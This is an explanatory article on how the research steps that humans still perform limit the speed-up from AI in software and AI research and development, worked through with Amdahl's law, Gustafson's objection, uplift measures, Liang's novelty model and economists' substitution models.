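# Human bottlenecks in software research and development: how the steps AI does not perform limit the speed-up

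## The steps of software research and what a speed-up means

Software research and development means finding better methods for computers to follow and turning them into working programs. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, humans drove every step of AI development, according to *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026). AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But people still choose many of the problems and judge many of the results, and a change to an important program usually has to wait for someone's approval. How much do these human steps limit the overall speed, however fast AI does the rest?

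### One project from start to finish

Software research moves in a cycle. A researcher picks a problem, forms a hypothesis, implements the idea in code, tests it, interprets the results, and then writes them up or releases the changed program. The results usually raise another question, and the cycle starts again. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research similarly, into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

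A hypothetical but typical project shows what the steps involve. Training a language model means feeding it text and adjusting billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, so that it predicts the text better. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment, and engineers normally lower it as training goes on. A researcher at an AI company looks over the records of recent training runs and notices that the models were still improving fast when the rate began to fall. The records contain a dozen other oddities, but she picks this one because training is expensive and even a small saving would be worth a lot. She hypothesizes that keeping the rate high for longer and then lowering it steeply at the end will get the model to the same score with 5% less computing.

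To implement the idea, she has to add the formula for the new schedule and make it work in a training program that runs on thousands of chips at once, saves its state every hour and restarts after a crash. Her first version miscounts the training steps after a restart, and she spends a day finding out why.

Then she tests it by training small models with the old and new schedules. She does this at three sizes, several times each from different random starting points, and watches for runs that fail. The new schedule does better at the two smaller sizes and equally well at the largest. The lack of a gain at the largest size could be due to noise or a second bug. The gain could also really fade as models grow, which would make the idea useless for the very large model that the company wants to train. She does one more run, larger than the others, and sees a gain of about 3%.

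So she writes a memo, a colleague reviews the code, and the head of the training team decides whether the next big run will use the new schedule. By then she has a new hypothesis, that the gain depends on how much text the model processes between adjustments.

### Inventing an algorithm and implementing it

An algorithm is a step-by-step method precise enough for a machine to follow. Inventing one means finding a new method or seeing that a known one would work on a new problem. Implementing it means writing the code that makes a computer carry it out. In the project above, the invention can be described in one line, but implementing it takes days. In other projects, a mathematician may spend years on a method that a programmer then codes in an afternoon.

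*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, decide which ideas to pursue first and interpret unexpected results. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running, fix bugs and make programs more efficient. The jobs overlap, since finding a way to make a program more efficient can itself be an invention, but the distinction is useful because AI has advanced unevenly across the two. The report grew out of a workshop in July 2025, when AI seemed to provide most of its value in engineering, above all in coding. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that current benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, mainly cover software engineering and largely leave out generating and ranking research ideas.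 A high score is therefore evidence mainly about the engineering part of the cycle.

### Three measures of speed

A claim that AI makes research "50 times faster" is hard to interpret without knowing what has become faster. A *task speed-up* is how many times faster a person completes one step with AI than without it. *Researcher uplift* is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster a whole laboratory or field advances because of AI.

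Suppose the learning-rate project takes 100 hours of the researcher's own work, and AI speeds up implementation 50 times but leaves the other steps unchanged. Only her own hours count, because she works on other projects while the machines run.

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem, forming the hypothesis | 10 | 10 |
| Implementing | 65 | 1.3 |
| Testing | 5 | 5 |
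| Interpreting | 12 | 12 |
| Writing up and releasing | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 36.3 |

The task speed-up is 50. But she still needs 36.3 hours for a project that used to take 100, so her uplift is 100 ÷ 36.3, or about 2.75. Almost all of the remaining time goes to steps that AI did not perform. Anthropic has had the same problem in its own engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the general formula for such cases.

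Suppose all her colleagues also get the tool. Together they have time to finish 2.75 times as many projects, but suppose the company's computers can run only twice as many tests. The added projects also come from further down everyone's list of ideas, so assume they are worth 80% as much as the old ones on average. The laboratory then advances 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 times as fast as before, and this figure is the progress multiplier. Slow human steps explain the fall from 50 to 2.75, but the further fall to 1.8 comes from scarce computers and weaker ideas, so it should not be attributed to human bottlenecks.

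The essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* similarly separates labour from progress. It defines AI as accelerating research labour five times if it is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster. The research itself would not necessarily go five times faster, because labour is only one of its inputs.

Figures from inside Anthropic suggest that AI can raise staff productivity much more than it speeds up the improvement of models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been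 without AI, while the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. However, the productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the faster rise in scores has causes other than AI, although METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

### What it means for AI to do a step

"AI wrote the code" can mean that a researcher accepted a few suggested lines, or that the researcher typed a single sentence and left AI to do the rest. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, proposed a scale to distinguish these cases in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a United States government database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, which economists use to track automation. Its entry for computer scientists is too vague for tracking AI research, so Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks. The tasks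 fall into six categories, listed in Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Epoch AI tried to split a task in two if AI might plausibly take over one part long before the other.

It then rated each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic has adopted the scale, labelling the levels AL0 to AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The right-hand column below applies the levels to coding the new learning-rate schedule.

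| Level | Role of AI | Implementing the new schedule |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | The researcher writes everything herself |
| AL1 | Marginal: handy now and then, but the work goes on as before | She looks up the name of a function |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task | AI drafts some lines and spots a bug; she drives the work and reviews all of it |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | AI writes whole files; she makes the decisions and fits the pieces together |
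| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request | She describes the schedule in a sentence or two, corrects the course and approves the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous: works from end to end | The new schedule goes in with little or no involvement from her |

AL5 is much less demanding for one step than for a whole project. In Mint's account of Anthropic's usage, an AI system at AL5 for a whole project would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a human. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5.

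The scale records who does the work, not how long it takes. At AL4 somebody still has to read the result and approve it. If the researcher needs 13 hours to check the AI's code instead of 1.3, her task speed-up drops from 50 to 5 and her uplift from 2.75 to about 2.1, but the step stays at AL4. Checking times this long are a realistic worry. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck for the output of AI agents, systems that carry out long pieces of work on their own. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

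The list of steps can also change, because some human steps may become unnecessary and AI may create new ones for people when it takes over others. Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective, and its researchers note that AI systems might not need to do some human tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings, if they can pass results to one another in other ways. Future systems might even make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that people's role may shift towards verifying how experiments are designed and run.

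### Why forecasters care

AI research differs from other software research in that its product can do the research. If AI speeds up the work of improving AI, the improved AI can speed up that work further.

Much of the discussion concerns *software progress*, meaning improvement from better algorithms, code, data and methods on unchanged hardware. The learning-rate project is a small example, since the company gets the same model from the same chips with 3% less computing. Chan, Winter and colleagues give two reasons for considering software first. AI systems are rapidly getting better at the work that produces software progress, and a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

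I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion", as Toner and colleagues recount. A *software intelligence explosion* is the narrower possibility that AI progress accelerates and keeps itself accelerating through better software alone, while the hardware and the human staff stay the same. In the version that Chan, Winter and colleagues describe, AI systems first enlarge the research workforce by doing more of its tasks, faster and better than people. That workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Once AI matches human experts at this work, at running costs like today's, the computers of a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

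Whether the loop would sustain itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total effort spent on it. If *r* is below 1, progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps growing. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with substantial uncertainty. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

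That calculation assumes full automation, so it leaves out the steps that humans still perform. A million tireless programmers would not shorten the 35 hours that the researcher in the example spends on everything except implementing. The same paper lists four frictions: tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, and processes that take a long time, such as training runs of three months or more. Tasks that resist automation are also one of the main reasons for doubting that AI will quickly accelerate its own improvement.

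Experts have not settled the matter. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid movement towards very high automation and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. New data may not reconcile them, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Chan, Winter and colleagues lean towards the first view. They cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion despite the tasks that remain unautomated. But they call this evidence indirect and acknowledge a lack of data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly those tasks would constrain the rest.

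## The arithmetic of a step that stays slow

In the learning-rate project, AI wrote the code 50 times faster but made the researcher only 2.75 times as productive. The formula behind this result needs two numbers. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes to the steps AI speeds up, and let *s* be the task speed-up on those steps. If the whole job took a time *T*, the other steps still take (1 − *p*)*T*, while the steps that AI speeds up shrink from *pT* to *pT*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up *S*, and *T* cancels out:

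*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* falls towards zero, so *S* can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), the *ceiling*. When AI cannot yet do the remaining steps, 1 − *p* is the *human-only share*, the fraction of the work that people must still do, with each step weighted by the time people would need for it. The learning-rate researcher had a human-only share of 35%, which gave a ceiling of about 2.86, and her speed-up was already close to it.

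The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer who was writing about computers. For over a decade, some designers had argued that single processors were reaching their limits and that large gains would have to come from many processors working together. Amdahl (1967) replied that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs were for managing data, or "housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. A machine built for one purpose might halve that share, and Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. (With a share of 20%, the formula gives a limit of five times.) His paper contains no equations, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote out the formula and the ceiling to argue that people were misusing them.

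Amdahl did not regard bottlenecks as permanent. He wrote that designers of single computers had overcome one bottleneck after another, although it was always difficult to foresee how they would do it.

### A 20-day project

Suppose a project takes 20 working days: 3 to form the hypothesis, 8 to implement it, 4 to test it, 3 to interpret the results and 2 to write them up. AI takes over implementation and testing and does both 50 times faster. Those 12 days become 0.24 days, the human steps still take 8 days, and the project takes 8.24 days. The speed-up is 2.4, and it would be only 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 if implementation and testing took no time at all.

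Automating the two-day write-up would speed up the project more than making the AI a hundred times faster at the steps it already does. If AI worked 5,000 times faster instead of 50, implementation and testing would take about a minute instead of about two hours, but the overall speed-up would rise only from 2.43 to 2.50. If the original AI also did the write-up, the project would take 6.28 days, for a speed-up of 3.2 against a ceiling of 3.3.

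| Steps that AI does 50 times faster | Days per project | Speed-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation, testing | 8.24 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| The same and the write-up | 6.28 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| The same and interpretation | 3.34 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| All five | 0.40 | 50 | None |

Each step that AI takes over raises the speed-up by more than the one before, because the days it saves are a larger share of the time that remains. Interpretation and the hypothesis both take three days, but automating interpretation raises the speed-up from 3.2 to 6, while automating the hypothesis, the last human step, raises it from 6 to 50. Whether AI is 50 or 5,000 times faster makes little difference until that last step is automated. People who expect one step to stay human for decades and people who expect AI to take over every step can therefore use the same formula and reach very different forecasts.

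### One project and a year of projects

The formula treats a job as a fixed list of steps, done one after another and in the same amounts for every project, but real projects differ in all three respects.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the formula to chip design and finds that making a fifth of the work 20 times faster with AI makes the whole only 1.235 times faster. But Wang adds that steps in real workflows often overlap. The time from start to finish depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. If the researcher drafts her memo while the tests run, the project ends sooner even though the amount of work is the same. Faster coding saves no time if the code would have been ready before a compulsory review meeting anyway.

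The time one project takes and the number of projects finished per year can therefore improve by different amounts. If the 20-day project also needs a 10-day training run, during which the researcher can work on something else, its total time falls from 30 days to 18.24, which is 1.6 times faster. Her own work on each project falls from 20 days to 8.24. In a year of 240 working days, she can then finish 29 projects instead of 12, or 2.4 times as many, provided the company has enough computers to run the training for several projects at once. Amdahl's formula gives both speed-ups if *p* is a share of the project's total time for the first and a share of her working time for the second.

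Which answer matters depends on whether the projects build on each other. The learning-rate researcher got her second hypothesis from the results of her first project, so ten people could not have worked through a chain of ten such projects at once, though they could have worked on ten unrelated ideas. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar distinction between *serial* labour acceleration, in which the existing staff work several times faster, and *parallel* labour acceleration, in which the company has several times as many staff. It rates the parallel kind as much less useful for the same multiple.

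### Projects that grow

Gustafson's objection to Amdahl's formula concerned the amounts of work. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, he and his colleagues ran three practical programs, with serial shares between 0.4% and 0.8%, on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula limits such programs to a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times, but the team achieved between 1,016 and 1,021.

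They had run larger problems rather than running the old ones faster. Given a more powerful machine, engineers simulate a beam or a fluid in finer detail. This adds work that many processors can share, while serial steps such as loading the program take about as long as before. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and asked how long one processor would have needed for the larger job.

The same can happen in research. Suppose the researcher still spends 20 days on a project, 8 of them on the human steps, and lets AI implement and test for the other 12. At 50 times human speed, AI does work that would have taken her 600 days, so the whole project would have taken her 608 days and the speed-up is 30.4. The tool and the human steps are the same as before, but the speed-up has risen from 2.4 to 30.4 because the project has grown. She has not become 30 times as useful, because few hypotheses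 that used to get 12 days of coding and testing are worth 600.

In a note on productivity, METR (2026) puts limits on how useful she has become. It compares three quantities:

- *uplift on old tasks*, or how much faster people could do the work they did before AI, which corresponds to Amdahl's calculation;
- *uplift on new tasks*, or how much longer the work they do now would have taken without AI, which corresponds to Gustafson's;
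- *uplift in value*, or how much more valuable their output has become.

Under simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the uplift on the old tasks and the uplift on the new ones. In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and proposing code changes. AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. The engineer's uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, and the value of the work, by the measure METR chose for the example, rises 2.24 times. The reasoning assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly, which they may not do. Where the uplift in value falls between the two limits depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one kind of work makes up for less of another.

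Amdahl's formula is thus a cautious estimate, since it leaves out whatever people gain by changing what they do. There is some evidence that they do change it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked whether this could have happened if every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would free only that half for other work, so the amount of research, and of code, could at most double. With fixed proportions, an eightfold increase would be possible only if coding had taken at least 87.5% of the time.

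Kwa's figure of one half is a guess, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Some of the new code may also be wordier than the old, or barely useful. If most of it is barely useful, the proportions have changed but the limit on valuable research has hardly changed.

### Why people overstate their uplift

A researcher who no longer spends eight days on every implementation will probably think of those days when someone asks how much AI helps her, rather than the three days she still spends on the hypothesis, which feel the same as ever. Averaging the speed-ups also overstates the gain. Weighted by the old time shares, the average for the 20-day project is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 1 = 30.4, but the project is only 2.4 times faster. The average gives far too little weight to the steps that AI did not speed up, which now fill 97% of the remaining time.

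People also count work that they would never have done without AI. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give an example in *Formal Uplift*. One of them now uses an AI coding agent to build personal apps in minutes instead of months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. When such tasks make up much of the work, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

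Surveys show the expected gap between gains in speed and gains in value. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

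The same difficulty affects figures from AI companies. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in research teams at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without any AI. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped the company as much as if everyone worked about 1.55 times faster. The two estimates may differ partly because they define uplift differently, as Anthropic had not made clear what kind its staff were estimating.

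### Measuring the human-only share

The result of Amdahl's formula depends heavily on *p*, and the obvious way to estimate *p* is from how people spent their time before AI. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, does this with a 2019 study of 5,928 software developers at Microsoft, who spent around 44% of their time on coding, fixing bugs, testing, documentation and code review. By the paper's calculation, if AI did all of that ten times faster, overall productivity would rise by a factor of only 1.66.

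But other studies give very different shares. Developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code and 17% in meetings. In *Time Warp* (2025), coding took about 11% and meetings about 12%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey in which coding, including debugging, refactoring and similar work, took more than 60%. If AI did only what each study calls coding, the ceiling would be 1.12 with a share of 11%, 1.4 with 29% and at least 2.5 with 60% or more. Much of the range comes from how coding is defined, so a ceiling calculated to two decimal places from any one survey is much less certain than it looks.

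Even an accurate time study records only what people did, whereas the ceiling depends on what they have to do. If the researcher spent three days interpreting results because nobody needed an answer sooner, she might manage it in one. The 20-day project would then take 6.24 days instead of 8.24, and the speed-up would exceed the supposed ceiling, although she could have saved those two days without AI. Developers would also prefer to divide their time differently. *Knowledge Activation* cites a study of 484 Microsoft developers who spent 11% of their time coding and wanted to spend 20%.

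The human-only share can also be underestimated, because programmers often work out what they want while they write the code. If one of the eight days of implementation was spent deciding what to build, and AI cannot make that decision, the human-only share is 9 days out of 20 and the ceiling is 2.2 instead of 2.5. Directing AI and checking its work also add human time that no study from before AI could have recorded, and work waiting for review can pile up.

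Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measuring how researchers currently spend their time, with software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. The software would separate ordinary research, such as designing experiments, from giving AI instructions and reviewing its output. They acknowledge that it would miss thinking done away from the computer, and that results from researchers with different skills or problems would be hard to combine. The record would at least show where the hours have gone since researchers started using AI. To find the minimum number of human hours needed, a company would also have to cut the hours on comparable projects until the results got worse.

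### Liang's model of novel decisions

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, measures the human share in decisions instead of hours. Liang models a task as a series of *E* small decisions. A fraction ν (nu) of them are novel, meaning that AI cannot reliably predict what the person wants. In the learning-rate project, naming a variable would be a routine decision, and whether to trust a disappointing result at the largest size would probably be a novel one. In Liang's model, ν takes the place of the serial share in Amdahl's law.

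People do four things in the model. They specify what they want in the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces that AI can handle. Each of these takes an amount of effort proportional to the number of decisions, so the total human effort *H* is:

*H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*ₔ) × *E*

The three *c* terms are the human effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing up the task. If any of the four terms in the brackets is above zero, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Better AI makes the terms smaller, but effort stays proportional to the size of the task until all four are zero. The person then makes one request, and the effort is the same however large the task is. The formula allows no intermediate case, such as effort that grows with the square root of the task's size.

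Under Liang's simulation settings, a task with 1,000 decisions, 100 of them novel, takes an average of 380 units of effort. Specifying the novel decisions takes 100 units, and checking all 1,000 takes 50, at 0.05 units each. AI gets 5% of the routine decisions and 70% of the novel ones wrong, an average of 115 errors, and correcting them takes the other 230 units, at 2 units each. A task with 2,000 decisions and the same share of novel ones would take 760 units. When 80% of the decisions are novel, the effort rises to almost 2 units per decision, about twice what Liang assumes for a person working without AI.

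The result rests on five assumptions, and Liang considers how each could fail.

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction can settle many smaller decisions, so specifying takes less effort |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant fraction is novel | The line blurs, but effort still grows in proportion if every decision has some chance of needing a person |
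| Checking requires inspecting the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs could keep the effort of checking constant |
| People know what they want from the start | In exploratory work they must also react to partial results, which takes more effort; an AI pursuing its own goals would need no instructions |
| AI does not learn during the task | The novel fraction could fall as work proceeds, and the effort of specifying might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size |

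Liang thought the last assumption was the most likely to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned in the required way. The first assumption also looks weak for software. A researcher who says "use the same format as the last experiment" settles hundreds of decisions in one sentence. Liang replies that larger tasks still need more such instructions, so in practice effort would grow almost in proportion to task size, but offers no measurements to support this.

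Research could speed up even if human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. If the sum in the brackets fell from 0.4 to 0.004, people could direct a hundred times as much work with the same effort. The speed of research depends on how small the sum is and how quickly it falls. Liang largely accepts this, writing that the model assumes the proportional growth more than it derives it, and that the real question is how fast ν is shrinking.

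Nobody has measured ν. Liang's simulations draw random decisions according to the model's assumptions, so they were bound to produce proportional growth. Liang also cites a 2025 trial by METR in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower, and explains the result by saying that ν must have been high. But the trial did not count novel decisions, so Liang is inferring the high ν from the slowdown it is meant to explain. Liang also considers a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Liang argues that Amdahl's law gives this timeline if 10% of scientific work is serial insight. A 10% share limits the speed-up to a factor of 10, which gives ten years, but five years would require a speed-up of 20 and a share of no more than 5%. Liang has no evidence for either percentage.

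Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring ν. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures cannot simply be used as ν, because a person may make a choice that AI would have predicted correctly. The study also left out sessions in which the agent ran without a person, where the human share is likely to be smallest.

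## How far more of one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's formula assumes that every project needs its steps in fixed proportions, so running ten times as many tests adds nothing without a matching increase in hypotheses. Gustafson's engineers, however, used more computing when it became cheap and benefited from the extra. In research, the ceiling on the speed-up depends heavily on how much such extra work is worth.

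### A thousand experiments and one hypothesis

The learning-rate researcher found her new schedule because she noticed an oddity in the records of old training runs. Suppose she had noticed nothing, but had AI workers that could easily run a thousand small experiments, each with a schedule that varied when and how steeply the rate fell. If a long plateau with a steep drop at the end is among them, the search will find it, and the experiments will have replaced the hypothesis. Economists call two kinds of work *substitutes* when plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other.

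If all thousand runs instead vary only the starting rate, because nobody suspected that the timing mattered, they will give a precise estimate of the best starting rate but miss the gain from changing the timing. Another thousand runs would only make that estimate more precise. In this case experiments and hypotheses are *complements*, since more of one helps little without more of the other.

Most research probably falls between these cases. Even in the wide search, someone had to decide that schedules were worth a thousand runs. Similarly, the economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

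Some models of research add everyone's effort into a single total, so enough of one kind of work can always replace another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead treats AI research as a large set of complementary tasks.

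### The formula for combining tasks

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how flexible the mix of tasks is, based on how the mix responds to relative prices. If tests become 1% cheaper relative to hypotheses, a laboratory that spends its budget well will run about σ% more tests per hypothesis. If σ is 0, it keeps the same mix whatever the price. If σ is between 0 and 1, it runs more tests per hypothesis but spends a smaller share of its budget on them.

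To get from σ to the output of a whole laboratory, economists take a special kind of average over the tasks. In an ordinary average, a very high number can make up for a very low one. The average used here leans towards the low numbers, and leans harder the lower σ is. The calculation has three steps: raise the output of each task to a certain power, take the weighted average, and then undo the power. When σ is below 1 the power is negative, which turns large outputs into small numbers and so lets the scarce tasks dominate. In symbols:

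*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁^ρ + *w*₂*r*₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*R* is total research output, each *r* is the output of one task, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ stays the same whatever the mix of tasks.

Suppose a laboratory has only two tasks, producing hypotheses and testing them. The tasks have equal weight and each starts with an output of 1, so total output is also 1. AI then raises the output of tests to 1,000, while the output of hypotheses stays at 1.

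| σ | Kind of average | Output with 1,000 times the tests | Output with unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | Slightly more generous | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 32 | No limit |
| Infinite | Ordinary average | 500 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the thousandfold increase in tests already gives nearly as much as unlimited tests could. Such tasks are often called weak links, because the strength of the whole chain depends mostly on the weakest of them.

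### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth, including many services, take up a growing share. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. Something similar happened in the learning-rate project, where implementation fell from 65% of the researcher's hours to less than 4%.

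In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones combined Baumol's observation with a model of automation. They concluded that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. Suppose that in the two-task laboratory σ is 0.5, and the output of tests doubles every year while the output of hypotheses stays flat. Research output grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and about 0.1% in the tenth. If the output of hypotheses rose by 1% a year instead, growth in research output would eventually settle at 1% a year, however fast the output of tests grew.

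Aghion and colleagues also applied the model to the production of new ideas. When σ is below 1 and the automated share of research rises once and then stops, research speeds up, but the long-run growth rate usually does not change. The exception is a special case in which constant research effort can sustain constant growth forever. At σ = 1, a single rise in automation permanently raises long-run growth. Above 1, growth explodes under fairly general conditions without any further automation, because the economy can keep adding machines and no longer needs researchers. Aghion and colleagues take this as a reason to think σ is below 1. They also point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

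### The ceiling when researchers change jobs

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and ten equally important tasks, with ten people on each. AI takes over six of the tasks and does them in unlimited amounts. The 60 people who used to do them move to the other four tasks, which now have 25 people each instead of ten.

If extra code and tests are useless without extra hypotheses, research output rises by a factor of 2.5, the same as the number of people on each human task. This is Amdahl's ceiling for the 20-day project, in which AI also took over 60% of the work. But if the tasks can replace each other at all, the extra code and tests partly make up for the scarcer human work, and output rises by more.

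For the general case, let α (alpha) be the automated share of the work, so that 1 − α is the human-only share. Before AI, *L* researchers spread evenly over all the tasks produce an output of *L*, in suitable units. Afterwards they all work on the human tasks, and each of those gets *L*/(1 − α). The automated tasks drop out of the formula, because a negative power of an enormous number is practically zero. What remains is

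*R* = [(1 − α) × (*L*/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = *L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Dividing by the original output *L* gives the ceiling, (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)). Tadepalli proves that no other assignment of people to tasks could do better. The same factor appears in the model by Aghion and colleagues, who explain that automation concentrates a fixed number of people on fewer tasks.

| Automated share α | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
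|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

At σ = 0 the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's ceiling. As σ approaches 1 the exponent becomes more negative without limit, and at σ = 1 or above there is no ceiling. Between those two points, the ceilings in the table are extremely sensitive to σ. Tadepalli considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83. With 90% of the work automated, the ceiling is 10 at the bottom of that range and about 760,000 at the top, so even an exact figure for the automated share would leave the ceiling very uncertain.

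The larger entries need a lot of AI labour as well as a high σ. Tadepalli shows that total research output cannot exceed the combined effort of people and AI, counted in researchers. With 90% automation and σ = 0.61, the ceiling on the speed-up is about 370. The formula gives a speed-up of 11 if the AI workforce is equivalent to ten times the human staff, 68 if it is a hundred times, and about 210 if it is a thousand times. A laboratory far below its ceiling could therefore be short of AI workers rather than people.

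The ceiling also assumes that the people whose jobs AI has taken over are just as useful in the jobs that remain. A good programmer may be poor at choosing research problems. If ten times as many people look for hypotheses, they will often find the same ones, and Tadepalli uses a separate parameter to discount research for this duplication.

If nobody changes jobs, the gain is much smaller. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for that case, (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)), where *s* is the share of all spending that goes to the tasks AI makes unlimited. With *s* at 60%, there is no gain at σ = 0, a 2.5-fold gain at σ = 0.5 and a 4.2-fold gain at σ = 0.61. They also use the formula to estimate the effect on the whole economy if everything that software does today became infinitely productive. Because software makes up about 2% of American output, output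 would rise by only about 2% at σ = 0.5.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Most research already uses machines, and a laboratory can spend its money on either machines or people. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes both facts in a model in which a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it as well as it can. (Benjamin Jones is one of the two Joneses in the 2017 paper. Charles Jones is the other, and also Tonetti's co-author.) In this model AI's effect on progress depends on three things:

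- the share of research tasks that machines can do;
- how productive machines are at those tasks;
- how strong the bottlenecks are, which he measures with a number θ (theta), the same quantity as ρ above.

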